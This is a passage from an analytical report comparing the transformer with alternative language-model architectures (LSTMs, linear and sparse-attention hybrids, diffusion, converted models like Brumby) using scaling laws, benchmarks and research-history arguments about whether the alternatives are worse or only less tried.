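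Simple arithmetic supports the sceptic. If a design had a 0.8 chance of coping with any given task, and its results on different tasks were independent, its chance of coping with all ten of a set of tasks would be $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11. Real tasks overlap, so the true figure would be higher, but success on each task separately is still weaker evidence than success on all of them at once.

Training is also easier in narrow fields. The rules of chess determine who won, and Lean checks whether a proof is valid, so a system can produce its own practice material and have it marked automatically. There is no comparable check for whether a legal summary is good. Human text contains examples of nearly everything, which gives an advantage to designs that learn efficiently from text. We can't infer from the results in chess how many designs do that.

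Broad systems have also gained narrow skills more often than narrow systems have become broad. No chess program has turned into a language model, but the language model GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct can play chess, although OpenAI didn't build it to. This model, now very old, had a rating of 1755 against other chess programs and solved 66.5% of Ruoss and colleagues' chess puzzles.

The newest systems in these fields even seem to be converging on transformers, the sceptic's favoured family, since SimpleFold and recent Leela networks both use them. But convergence can reflect where people put their effort. Ruoss and colleagues briefly tried a convolutional network, the older type that AlphaZero used. It solved 17.3% of chess puzzles, while a transformer in the same small-scale test solved 83.3%. The Leela network in their tournament was also convolutional, and its value network solved 95.9% without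 search, slightly more than the 95.4% of their largest transformer. So 17.3% was plainly not a limit on convolutional networks. Leela's developers had spent years refining their networks for chess, while Ruoss and colleagues say they hadn't tuned theirs much. The two convolutional networks also differed in size and training data.

From 1997 until 2017, the strongest chess programs also all came from one family of designs, which used alpha-beta search with handmade evaluations. Someone who argued in 2016 that nothing else would work would have been proved wrong within about a year, despite having almost two decades of evidence, a much longer record than large language models have today.

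Chess is in this comparison because researchers found a second design that worked, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that one design can be the only one known to work for a long time while another remains undiscovered, but not how often this happens. Estimating that would require a list of fields chosen before checking which ones had a second design.

These three fields give little reason to expect another family of designs to reach broad ability soon, and even less reason to conclude that none can. The dependence on teachers probably does carry over, because language models' outputs are plentiful and easy to obtain, and developers already train on each other's. If a very different architecture reaches broad ability after learning from a transformer's answers, it will have relied on an existing system, as Ruoss and colleagues' chess model did. An equivalent of AlphaZero would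 have to learn from human text or its own experience, without copying a transformer.

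## How closely do other architectures match the transformer on language?

No attention-free model is known to match the best transformers on language. Hybrids, which keep attention in only some layers, come much closer, and several companies now build very large ones. A gap that looks tolerable in a small experiment can widen as training runs grow.

### Two curves that move apart

The compute-efficiency factor, the ratio of the compute two designs need for the same performance, may depend on which level of prediction error one chooses. Scaling laws usually take the form

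$$L - E = A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $L$ is the prediction error, $C$ the training compute, and $E$ the part of the error that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. A larger $\alpha$ means that the error falls faster as compute grows. Write $\ell$ for the removable error, $L - E$. A design then needs compute $(A/\ell)^{1/\alpha}$ to reach $\ell$, so the factor between a slow design (1) and a fast one (2) is

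$$F(\ell) = \frac{(A_1/\ell)^{1/\alpha_1}}{(A_2/\ell)^{1/\alpha_2}}.$$

If the exponents are equal, $\ell$ cancels and the factor is the same at every scale. If $\alpha_1$ is smaller than $\alpha_2$, the factor grows without limit as the error falls.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured these curves for the transformer and the LSTM, the standard recurrent network before 2017. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each. The fitted exponent was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a removable error of 3.4, and 29 times to reach 2.5.

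With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the factor by $10^{0.093/0.067 - 1}$, or about 2.4. The next table starts from the measured factor of 29 and extends the curves to larger runs, assuming for simplicity that a dollar buys $10^{18}$ operations.

| Transformer's compute | Transformer's cost | Factor | Cost of an equally good LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.4 \times 10^{16}$ | 3 cents | 29 | $1 |
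| $10^{20}$ | $100 | 640 | $64,000 |
| $10^{22}$ | $10,000 | 3,800 | $38 million |
| $10^{24}$ | $1 million | 23,000 | $23 billion |

A team with a million dollars could train an LSTM that matches the $100 transformer, but not one that matches the $10,000 transformer. The curves don't rule out the better LSTM, but it isn't achievable on that budget, and an LSTM that matches a somewhat more expensive transformer isn't achievable on anyone's budget.

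Only the first row is near the sizes that Gundlach and colleagues trained, so the other rows are illustrations. The paper gives smaller factors for large runs because it fixes the LSTM's budget instead of the transformer's. An early-style transformer would need 1/352 as many operations to match an LSTM trained with $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, the paper's figure for a 2023 budget.

An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a gain of about 3,360. The largest part is a factor of 352 from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The later move to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else they include contributes about 2.6. The first two make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both gains grow with compute.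 By contrast, undoing four later refinements of the transformer at once barely changed its scaling exponent, from 0.093 to 0.089.

These totals depend heavily on the exponents. In the paper, changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, with the curves fixed at $10^{16}$ operations, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Better settings might also have helped the LSTM, since little has been published on how to scale one. The test used a plain LSTM of the kind available in 2012, so its factor doesn't apply to Mamba or to xLSTM, a modern redesign of the LSTM.

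Small tests can also lead researchers to overlook a good design. An architecture that improves faster with scale than the transformer may do worse in those tests and overtake it only at a scale its inventors can't afford. Gundlach and colleagues therefore argue that limits on compute would slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use.

### Small differences on language, large ones elsewhere

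*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether transformers are well suited to text but badly suited to other things. The team replaced the softmax in attention and the activation function (a fixed curve that each feed-forward layer applies to its signals) with adjustable curves. They fitted these curves to one dataset, using examples held out from the training of the weights. They then froze the curves and trained a new model from scratch, so that the comparison with a standard transformer was fair.

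On simple algorithmic tasks, the fitted designs did far better. They learned to add four-digit numbers and work out nested sums in modular arithmetic two to three times faster. On some tasks, they also removed large differences between training runs that started from different random weights. But a design fitted to one task rarely helped on another, and often did worse there than the standard transformer.

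The improvements on language were small. The team trained twelve sizes of model on a collection of children's stories. In ten of the twelve, the best fitted design changed the accuracy of next-token prediction by less than one percentage point, and in one of those ten it lowered accuracy. The largest gain was 2.4 points. Gains on computer code were somewhat larger than on ordinary text, and designs fitted to one language dataset worked about as well on the others. Designs that replaced the softmax at best matched the original.

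Small changes to a transformer therefore seem to gain little on language, at least in models of this size. Narang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues likewise found that few published modifications carried over. But Teney and colleagues tested only variants of the transformer, so their study can't show whether a very different network would do better.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a transformer with five networks that carry information forward in a state of fixed size: Mamba, Gated DeltaNet, RWKV, xLSTM and a linear recurrent network. It also tests MLP-Mixer, which combines tokens using learned weights for each pair of positions, whatever the tokens are.

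In one task, the model sees 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more. Each new bit depends on whether three particular earlier bits, which the model must identify, contain an odd number of ones. MLP-Mixer learned the task completely and the transformer learned part of it, while the others learned almost nothing. With 32 bits, only MLP-Mixer made any progress. In the second task, a row of coloured cells changes step by step according to a local rule, which the model must infer from the earlier steps. The transformer did best on this task.

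The alternatives with a fixed-size state trailed on both tasks, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The models were tiny, with one layer for the first task and four for the second, and they were trained for only 10,000 steps. When Baherwani and colleagues pushed the transformer's attention towards the right positions, it learned almost at once, even on versions it had made no progress on before. This suggests that the transformer's main difficulty was finding the pattern. The recurrent networks may have failed for the same reason. If so, more training or a different starting point could have helped them. The relevant positions were also the same in every example, whereas reading ordinary text requires finding earlier passages by their content.

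### What the benchmarks showed by 2025

Many of the alternatives also have scores on ordinary language benchmarks. *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025) reviews these scores for sub-quadratic models, whose computation grows more slowly than the square of the text's length, and for hybrids that include sub-quadratic components. The table gives some of the scores on MMLU, the set of exam questions, and on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage.

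| Model | Design | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV7-World3, 1.5 billion parameters | Recurrent | 43.3 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Transformer | 32.1 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Transformer | 60.9 | 67.9 |
| Griffin, 14 billion | Recurrent layers with local attention | 49.5 | 81.4 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | Transformer | 79.7 | 84.3 |
| Jamba, 52 billion | Mamba with some full attention | 67.4 | 87.1 |
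| Mixtral, 56 billion | Transformer | 70.6 | 84.4 |

Among the small models, the recurrent RWKV7 beats both transformers on HellaSwag and scores between them on MMLU. Griffin is 3 points behind the transformer of its size on HellaSwag but 30 behind on MMLU. Architecture can't explain all of the MMLU gap, because the two transformers at the top of the table differ by almost 29 points on that test. Scores on exam questions depend heavily on training data, which differed between these models.

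The review by Fichtl and colleagues includes no purely sub-quadratic model without attention above 14 billion parameters. In October 2025, no model in the top ten of Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by public vote, was known to use an alternative architecture. Fichtl and colleagues expected full attention to remain central to the strongest models, with hybrids catching up.

According to a later version of the review, this happened quickly, and by 13 May 2026 models it classes as hybrids had reached the top 20 of the ranking for text and the top 5 for web development. But the examples it names, including Gemma-4-31b and DeepSeek-V4, combine full or compressed attention with forms of attention that need less computation. Some layers use sliding-window attention, which covers only a fixed distance back, and others use sparse attention, which covers only selected earlier tokens. This report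 uses a narrower definition, in which a hybrid replaces attention in some layers with a mechanism that needs less computation, so it counts these models as transformers.

### The hybrids of 2026

Models that replace attention in most layers have also become common. Raschka's gallery of language models lists how many layers of each kind these models have. The percentages in the table count only layers that move information between tokens, and "full attention" means attention to all the text so far.

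| Model | Layers | Any attention | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 linear, 16 full attention | 25% | 25% |
| Kimi K3 | 69 linear, 24 full attention | 26% | 26% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 48 Mamba, 12 full attention | 20% | 20% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 34 linear, 11 sparse attention | 24% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 36 linear, 12 sparse attention | 25% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 40 sliding-window, 8 full attention | 100% | 17% |
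| MiniMax M3 | 57 sparse attention, 3 full attention | 100% | 5% |

Qwen3.6-27B keeps Qwen3.5's layout of three linear layers for each attention layer. Kimi K3, also a hybrid, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so hybrids now match the largest openly documented models in size. Developers choose hybrids mainly to save memory. Kimi K3 stores about 27 kilobytes per token of context, while a model in the preceding Kimi K2 series, with attention in every layer and about a third as many parameters, stores 69.

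The two models with no full attention are newer. *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* (李, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology site Leiphone, takes the figures for GLM-5.3-Flash from the model's configuration file. The model's linear layers follow a design from Kimi's developer, and its sparse layers follow one from DeepSeek. Until this year, most hybrids had kept a few full-attention layers as a safeguard. Developers are now starting to replace those too, usually with another kind of attention.

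MiniMax has tried most of these designs in turn. According to 李, the company decided in late 2023 to build its next main model on linear attention. Zhong Yiran, the researcher behind the idea, put the chance of success near 99%, while the company's founder put it at about 50%. A purely linear model of around 15 billion parameters performed almost as well as a transformer, but larger versions had trouble retrieving exact details from long texts, as models with a fixed-size state usually do.

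MiniMax added one full-attention layer after every seven linear-attention layers. It ran about 3,700 small training experiments before committing to MiniMax-01, a model of 456 billion parameters released in January 2025. The hybrid later proved worse than full attention at questions that require several linked steps of reasoning, a second weakness that the benchmarks used during development had not revealed.

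The team found a remedy that worked in small experiments, but couldn't be sure that a larger model wouldn't have other weaknesses. MiniMax therefore went back to full attention for its next model, M2, which made it more expensive to run but more predictable. In June 2026 the next generation, M3, switched to sparse attention in nearly every layer, because full attention had become too expensive for software agents, which accumulate long histories of searches, code and error messages. MiniMax says M3 needs about a twentieth of its predecessor's computation per token when the text is a million tokens long.

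This history is good evidence that a match at 15 billion parameters doesn't guarantee one at 456 billion. It doesn't show that linear hybrids fail in general, because MiniMax could observe only its own version, and Kimi K3 is a linear hybrid about six times larger than MiniMax-01, with more attention layers and a newer linear mechanism.

Comparisons between companies' models can't separate the effects of architecture from those of data and training, so controlled experiments are more informative, even if they are smaller. 机器之心's *混合架构用线性注意力还是滑窗注意力？* (2026) describes one such study and was written by its first author. A team at Fudan University trained hybrids at four sizes, from 376 million to 3 billion parameters. Some combined full attention with sliding-window layers, others with linear-attention layers. Every model trained first on texts of up to 4,000 tokens and then on texts of up to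 32,000.

After the first stage, the sliding-window hybrids did better than the linear hybrids on texts longer than any in their training data. After the second, the linear hybrids did better on long texts. Wider windows and a training objective that gives more weight to distant context then brought the sliding-window hybrids close to the linear ones. The team also improved the linear hybrids on unfamiliar lengths by restricting how far back their linear layers could reach during use. With this change, a model trained on texts of 4,000 tokens found a hidden item in texts of 64,000 tokens every time, although this is one of the easier long-text tests.

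Sliding windows performed best after the first stage, but linear attention performed best after the second. The differences between hybrids in these experiments are small enough that the training procedure can change their ranking.

### Diffusion and BDH-CQ

Wang, He and colleagues estimated a compute-efficiency factor between 3.0 and 17.8 for text diffusion relative to next-token models. The LSTM results show that the factor at one compute budget isn't enough to predict the factor at another, so a team planning a much larger run would need the scaling curves for both kinds of model.

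Developers have built fairly large diffusion language models. Google demonstrated an experimental Gemini Diffusion in 2025, and Ant Group later released LLaDA2.0, with up to 100 billion parameters. Ant Group started from next-token models it had already trained, so LLaDA2.0 shows that diffusion can work at that size, but not how much compute it would take to train such a model from scratch.

The start-up Pathway is trying a larger departure from the standard transformer. It reports a modest score for its BDH-CQ on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, along with a claim about cost. Comparing its efficiency with a transformer's would require the transformer's cost at the same score, because the last few points on a benchmark are often the most expensive. Grid puzzles also don't measure how well a model handles language.

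### Replacing attention in a trained model

Training a new architecture from scratch is expensive, so some teams avoid most of the cost by converting an existing transformer. In 2025, the company Manifest AI took Qwen3-14B and replaced its attention layers with power retention, a mechanism that keeps a state of fixed size. It then trained the network further until it had recovered most of its abilities. Manifest AI said that the resulting model, Brumby-14B, performed about as well as transformers of similar size, and that the retraining took 60 hours on 32 Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $4,000.

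The $4,000 paid for very little of the training behind the model. Qwen3's developers reported training on about 36 trillion tokens. For a 14.8-billion-parameter model, the usual estimate $6ND$ gives $3.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Thirty-two H100s running at their theoretical peak for 60 hours would perform only about $7 \times 10^{21}$. Over 99.7% of the computation behind Brumby therefore went into training a transformer.

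If Brumby performs as reported, a network without attention can handle language at that level, given the right weights. Converting a transformer doesn't show whether training could find such weights without a transformer's help, or how much compute that would take. In the puzzles from Baherwani and colleagues, finding the pattern was the difficult part, and a converted model keeps most of what the transformer learned. Its feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters, come from the original.

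In the teacher-student terms used earlier, Brumby is a student that started with most of its teacher's weights. It is good evidence that power retention can run a language model, but it barely raises the probability that an attention-free design could have reached the same level first. To test that, someone would have to train both designs from random weights on the same data, at several sizes, and compare the curves.

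Companies use milder conversions in their own products. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from November 2026, is Kimi K3 with its 24 full-attention layers changed to sparse ones, according to Raschka's gallery. Fichtl and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 switched from full to sparse attention partway through training. Conversion often makes sense for a company that already has a good transformer, and it lets many more teams build architectures that need less compute. A growing share of the alternatives in use will therefore be derived from transformers.

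### The bet on 1 January 2027

Researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a public bet on whether the transformer will keep its lead. Frankle wins if a "transformer-like" model still holds the state of the art on most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027, and Rush wins otherwise. The bet is still open, and its terms don't specify how to classify a hybrid.

If any use of attention makes a model transformer-like, every model in the table of 2026 designs qualifies. Frankle would then almost certainly win, since attention-free models rank far below the top.

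Requiring attention in most layers would exclude Qwen3.6, Kimi K3, Nemotron 3 Ultra and GLM-5.3-Flash, but keep Gemma 4 and MiniMax M3. Requiring full attention in most layers would exclude all seven models, which seems too strict, because most people would call MiniMax M3 a transformer. Another test, closer to what the bet is about, would be to remove a model's attention layers and see what it loses. MiniMax's trouble with retrieval suggests that a few attention layers can matter more than their share implies, but nobody has published such a test for each leading model.

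Applying any rule stricter than the first also requires knowing the architecture of the leading models, and OpenAI hasn't published GPT-6 Astra's. A judge would have to presume that it is a conventional transformer, or ask people who aren't allowed to disclose it. Text diffusion models are easier to classify because the network inside them is usually a transformer, so if they won, Frankle would normally win the bet.

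The easiest way to settle the bet is therefore to let any use of attention count. Under that rule, Frankle could win even if three quarters of the winning model's layers did not use attention.

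## Are the alternatives worse, or only less tried?

Attention-free language models trail the transformer, but that alone doesn't show that they are worse designs. Researchers have worked on transformers far longer and harder, and much of today's software was written with transformers in mind. Suppose a design costs $F$ times as much as a transformer that performs equally well. We can split that factor into three parts:

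$$F = F_{\text{design}} \times F_{\text{tuning}} \times F_{\text{hardware}}.$$

$F_{\text{design}}$ is how many times more operations the design would need if its developers had found the best settings for it. $F_{\text{tuning}}$ accounts for the extra operations it needs because they haven't. $F_{\text{hardware}}$ accounts for current chips and software running each operation less efficiently. With invented numbers, a factor of 12 might be $2 \times 2 \times 3$, where only the first 2 comes from the design itself. The design is worse if $F_{\text{design}}$ is above 1 and only less tried otherwise, although the full factor still applies to anyone building it today.

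### Chips, software and ideas

Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Chip makers build for existing markets, and programmers write tools for those chips. Together, the chips and tools make some operations fast and easy and leave others slow. Researchers can run more tests of ideas that rely on the fast operations, so those ideas improve sooner and look better. Their success then creates demand for chips that suit them even more closely.

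Hooker's main example is neural networks. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had many of the key ideas, including backpropagation, the algorithm that adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors. But ordinary processors (CPUs) carried out instructions mostly one after another, while a network needs huge numbers of multiplications that could run at the same time. The main AI programming languages, LISP and Prolog, were built for symbols and logic and were awkward for multiplying large tables of numbers. Neural networks therefore looked like a poor idea for decades. Graphics processors (GPUs), designed for video games, could do many multiplications at once, and researchers eventually had the software to train networks on them. Hooker contrasts a 2012 Google experiment, which used 16,000 CPU cores to learn to recognise cats, with an experiment a year later that used two CPU cores and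 four GPUs for the same task.

Software still gives the transformer an advantage. FlashAttention, released in 2022, computes ordinary attention exactly but moves much less data in and out of the GPU's main memory, which made long texts faster to process without changing the design. A rival design that needs fewer operations can run more slowly until someone writes equally good software for it.

However, "lottery" makes the outcome sound more random than it was. The transformer's inventors knew what chips they had and chose a design that could process a whole passage at once. Mamba's inventors also wrote GPU code for it. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that text diffusion might be a better approach that lacks efficient hardware, but this isn't a very convincing example, because most text diffusion models are transformers themselves and filling in many tokens at once suits GPUs well. Hooker's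 historical cases show that a good idea can be overlooked because it doesn't suit the hardware, but nobody can measure how much difference the hardware made, since we can't repeat the 1990s with different chips.

### Has AI research become narrower?

If hardware and fashion push everyone towards one design, research should become less varied. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) tested this in *A narrowing of AI research?*, using AI papers from a preprint archive of 1.84 million articles. They sorted the words in the abstracts into topics with software, kept 557 topics, and measured how evenly papers were spread across them and how different the topics were from one another.

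On the two measures that account for how evenly papers are spread, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and then stagnated from 2017. By these measures, the field was still more diverse in 2020 than in 2012, even though deep learning took over during those years. Some of the team's checks with other methods showed a decline after the rise.

Papers involving companies were less diverse than other papers on every measure. The evidence from individual organisations is weaker. Across the 188 that Klinger and colleagues compared, being a company was associated with lower diversity in 15 of 18 versions of the analysis, but the link was statistically significant in only five. (The paper's table marks all 18 as significant, which must be a mistake because some have $t$-values below 0.5.) Some leading universities, including MIT and Stanford, were among the least diverse organisations, along with Google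 and Microsoft.

These topics are also only a rough guide to system designs. A field could cover more topics, such as "medical imaging" and "advertising", while using the same architecture for all of them. The data end in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Frank's *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications* describes an earlier analysis of 60 years of publications, which found that scientific impact in AI was becoming less diverse and that companies were replacing universities as the field's hubs.

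*Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent analysis of 41 million papers. The analysis found that scientists who use AI tools publish more, while the range of themes they study as a group shrinks. Because it covers the natural sciences, it offers little evidence about how AI researchers choose architectures. Raschka's gallery, where only one of 138 language models has no self-attention, is cruder but more relevant.

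### What benchmarks reward

Lotfi and colleagues argue that ranking research by a few shared benchmarks favours whatever already does well on them. An established design comes with years of tuned settings, training recipes and software, and a new one has to recreate much of this to be comparable. When Narang and colleagues tuned the Universal Transformer, a modest search for better settings closed 62% of its gap with the ordinary transformer. It still performed worse, but the untuned result alone would have made the design look much weaker than it was.

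Machine translation shows the same problem over a longer period. Researchers had neural approaches to translation by 1997, but statistical systems, which relied on how often phrases matched in existing translations, dominated the benchmarks for many years. Neural systems began to win around 2014, once computers, data and training methods had improved. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that the better method eventually won on the benchmarks. The earlier scores were a sound reason to build a statistical translator in 2000, but it would have been a mistake to treat them as a limit on neural translation.

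The choice of benchmark also affects which designs researchers try. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, said in a June 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that benchmarks become popular when existing methods can already make some progress on them. One group has a breakthrough, and others then try to beat it. A benchmark on which every known method fails attracts less work, so researchers may never try a design that would do well on it.

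Benchmarks don't stop every unproven idea. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to spot the fakes, didn't claim to beat existing methods. One reviewer doubted that it was strong enough, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited works in machine learning. All of these examples are also ideas that eventually succeeded. Many other ideas presumably scored badly because they were bad, and unless we count them, we can't tell how often a low score is misleading.

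### Copying a recipe that works

A published success gives other developers a reason to copy its design. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Ben Cottier, Rethink Priorities, late 2022) traces how models like GPT-3 spread after OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later. Meta completed the first successful replication, OPT-175B, after about two years.

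DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers to build a model like GPT-3. According to Cottier, they hadn't built one mainly because they didn't realise how useful it would be, or how predictably it would improve with size. He ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the most important factor that sped up the later models.

Copying was also cheap. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent $49 million on compute for GPT-3, including trial and error, while Meta spent $6 million on OPT-175B. Better chips explain much of the difference, and published methods and software also helped. A company in 2022 could therefore spend about $6 million on a design known to work, or try one that nobody had tested at that size. But Cottier studied only models similar to GPT-3, so we can't tell from his cases how many teams gave up other designs to build them.

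Capabilities now seem to spread faster. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest, which would make it nearly eight months. Some of that difference may come from outside providers that run the open models badly. These figures measure overall ability, so they aren't directly comparable with the two years it took to replicate GPT-3.

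Qwen3.6 and Kimi K3 were trained with the general recipe that DeepSeek's R1 had helped to spread, predicting text and then applying reinforcement learning, but their developers replaced most of the attention layers. Imitation may therefore narrow the choice of training method more than the choice of layers.

### Reasons to think the alternatives are worse

By mid-2023, researchers had proposed more than fifty ways to make attention more efficient or replace it, including compressed memories, recurrent layers and attention to only some of the text. Standard transformers still performed better in all but a few niches. With so many attempts, bad luck and poor tuning are less likely to explain the alternatives' weaker results, though many of the attempts were closely related and few were large.

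Companies also have a strong reason to look for cheaper designs. Epoch AI reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, and that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. A company that could offer the same quality with half the computation would benefit immediately. MiniMax built its linear-attention hybrid for this reason, then returned to full attention for a time because the hybrid was weaker at reasoning.

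Much of the relevant testing is private. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Chollet said the big laboratories had tried his puzzles, got bad results and published nothing. If they have done the same with attention-free models, those designs look less tried than they are, and the unpublished failures are evidence against them. But the laboratories may also have unpublished successes, since OpenAI hasn't disclosed the architecture of its best model.

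The cost incentive is weaker for more radical designs. Replacing some layers of a transformer saves money quickly, while a new training objective may need different data, software and staff before it saves anything. Some early alternatives have also been revived. Researchers proposed sparse attention for transformers in 2019 and linear attention by 2020, and both looked like failures in 2023. Three years later, newer versions of them are used in most layers of MiniMax M3 and Kimi K3. The original versions were probably worse than full attention, but abandoning the whole approach because of them would have been a mistake.

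### Did OpenAI delay general AI?

In the same interview, Chollet claimed that OpenAI had set back progress towards artificial general intelligence by "probably like 5-10 years". He said OpenAI had caused leading laboratories to stop publishing their research, and that excitement about language models had drawn people and money away from everything else. In 2015 or 2016, he said, about a thousandth as many people worked on AI, yet progress was faster because they explored more directions.

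His own figure weakens the argument, because a smaller share of the field doesn't have to mean less work in total. If the field has grown a thousandfold and only 1% of it works on other approaches, that is ten times as many people as the entire field had before it grew. Each of them may achieve less, though, because a competitive experiment now costs far more.

It's also doubtful that OpenAI made so much difference by itself. Cottier estimates that, without OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, another developer would have found one or the other within about six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. If pursuing language models was a mistake, then, other laboratories were close to making it too. His estimate doesn't cover the later excitement about ChatGPT or the shift to secrecy.

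Chollet's main evidence that language models were the wrong approach was that they failed on ARC puzzles, which most people find easy. *Thoughts on Francois Chollet's belief that LLMs are far away*, a forum discussion, includes the point that a delay of five to ten years makes sense only if whatever language models lack is hard to add. Six months after the interview, OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length, scored 87.5% on the puzzles, using 172 times the compute of a lower-compute setting. Chollet, whom Willison quotes, called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" and said that all intuition about AI's abilities would need updating. He could fairly reply that long reasoning was a new idea of the kind he had asked for. But OpenAI, the company he had blamed for the delay, produced it by building on language models, which he had called an off-ramp.

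Whether it is efficient to concentrate on a method that works depends on how good the neglected options are. Suppose the known method would reach some goal in 10 years with the whole field working on it, and an alternative would reach it in 5 if it works at all. Moving a tenth of the effort to the alternative would make the known method take 11.1 years, so the move shortens the average wait only if the alternative has more than an 18% chance of working. If the researchers who move were contributing only half as much as the average researcher, perhaps because they duplicated others' work, the known method would take 10.5 years without them, and a 10% chance would be enough.

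Individual researchers may not make that choice well for the field as a whole. Klinger and colleagues cite a 2011 economic model by Daron Acemoglu in which researchers favour the dominant technology even when continuing to develop a second one would be better for everyone, because most of the benefit of that work would go to others. This makes it plausible that too few people work on alternatives. That is a much weaker claim than Chollet's, which is true only if a neglected alternative works and would have been years faster.

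### Money for other routes

Investors have started to fund some of these alternatives. According to the news outlet Transformer, several prominent researchers have left leading AI companies to work on them, mostly on world models or reinforcement learning. A world model learns from observation to predict how a situation will change, including in response to an action.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs to build world models, and the company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. His approach, JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every word or pixel. In its best-known result so far, from Meta, a robot using V-JEPA 2 moved specific objects on command without having seen them before. V-JEPA 2 uses transformers to process video, so it differs from language models more in its objective and data than in its architecture.

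Inception, which builds text diffusion models, raised $50 million in November 2025. It had already reported that its Mercury Coder model could write over 1,000 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 chip, with coding scores similar to those of other companies' small, fast models. This is useful evidence about speed, but it doesn't show whether diffusion can match the strongest models. Established companies are also interested in other approaches. For example, Google DeepMind announced plans for large generative world models at the start of 2025.

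AMI Labs' funding is about 21 times what Cottier estimates OpenAI spent on compute for GPT-3, so lack of money no longer fully explains why nobody has tested such a route at that scale. A failure would still be hard to interpret, because a robot that moves objects and a chatbot that repairs software don't compete on the same task. Transformer notes that there is little hard evidence that scaling language models will stop working soon.

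### What a fair comparison would need

Training each design from scratch, as judging Brumby would require, could help us tell whether a design is worse or only less tried, if each design also got the same number of tuning runs at each size. Counting operations separately from dollars would then isolate $F_{\text{hardware}}$.

| Change to the experiment | If the design is worse | If it is only less tried |
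|---|---|---|
| More tuning runs for both designs | The gap shrinks, then stops shrinking | The gap closes |
| Operations counted instead of dollars | A gap remains | Any gap due to chips and software disappears |
| Larger training runs, tuned equally well | The gap persists or grows | No lasting gap appears |

The existing results suggest that the answer depends on the design. The LSTM is probably a worse design for language, since it fell further behind as models grew, even with a tuned learning rate. Text diffusion is less clear. Better scoring and design removed much of its measured gap, but some of that gain came from writing less in parallel. Purely linear models have trouble with exact retrieval that tuning can't fully fix. There is hardly any evidence either way for an architecture that nobody has trained beyond a few million parameters.

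A good test wouldn't be very expensive by the industry's standards. At $1 per $10^{18}$ operations, 100 tuning runs for each of five designs would cost $50,000 with runs of $10^{20}$ operations and $5 million with runs of $10^{22}$. One final run of $10^{24}$ operations for each design would add $5 million. The final runs matter because some weaknesses appear only at large sizes, as MiniMax found. The tests should include exact retrieval and multi-step reasoning. The total of about $10 million, with the larger tuning runs, doesn't include paying the engineers, who would have to write fast GPU code for each new design before anyone could compare the designs' dollar costs fairly.

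## Can a failure or a mathematical proof rule a design out?

A failed test rules out little unless the testers tried hard to make the system succeed. A mathematical proof can rule out far more, including systems nobody has built, but it applies only to systems that meet its assumptions. Critics have used both to argue that language models have reached a limit, but several of these arguments stopped applying when developers changed something the critic had treated as fixed.

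### Failed prompts

In 2020, when people were publishing GPT-3's mistakes as evidence of what it couldn't do, Gwern Branwen pointed out that sampling from a model (having it generate text) can prove that it has some knowledge but not that it lacks it. A failure shows only that one prompt didn't work with one choice of settings, and another prompt might work. On a benchmark about word meanings, for example, GPT-3 scored below chance with OpenAI's own prompt but above 70% with better prompts.

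GPT-3 also learned from text by people who make mistakes, so a wrong answer can be a plausible continuation. One user had it play Stephen Hawking and asked how many cookies are on three plates with one cookie each. "Hawking" answered eight. The model then wrote the user's next line too, which corrected the answer to three.

Settings can also hide an ability. The temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. A comment in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* explains that at temperature zero, the model gives the same answer every time, so it may always fail a question that it would almost always get right if it generated several answers and ranked them. Repeating the question at temperature zero therefore adds no evidence that the model lacks the ability.

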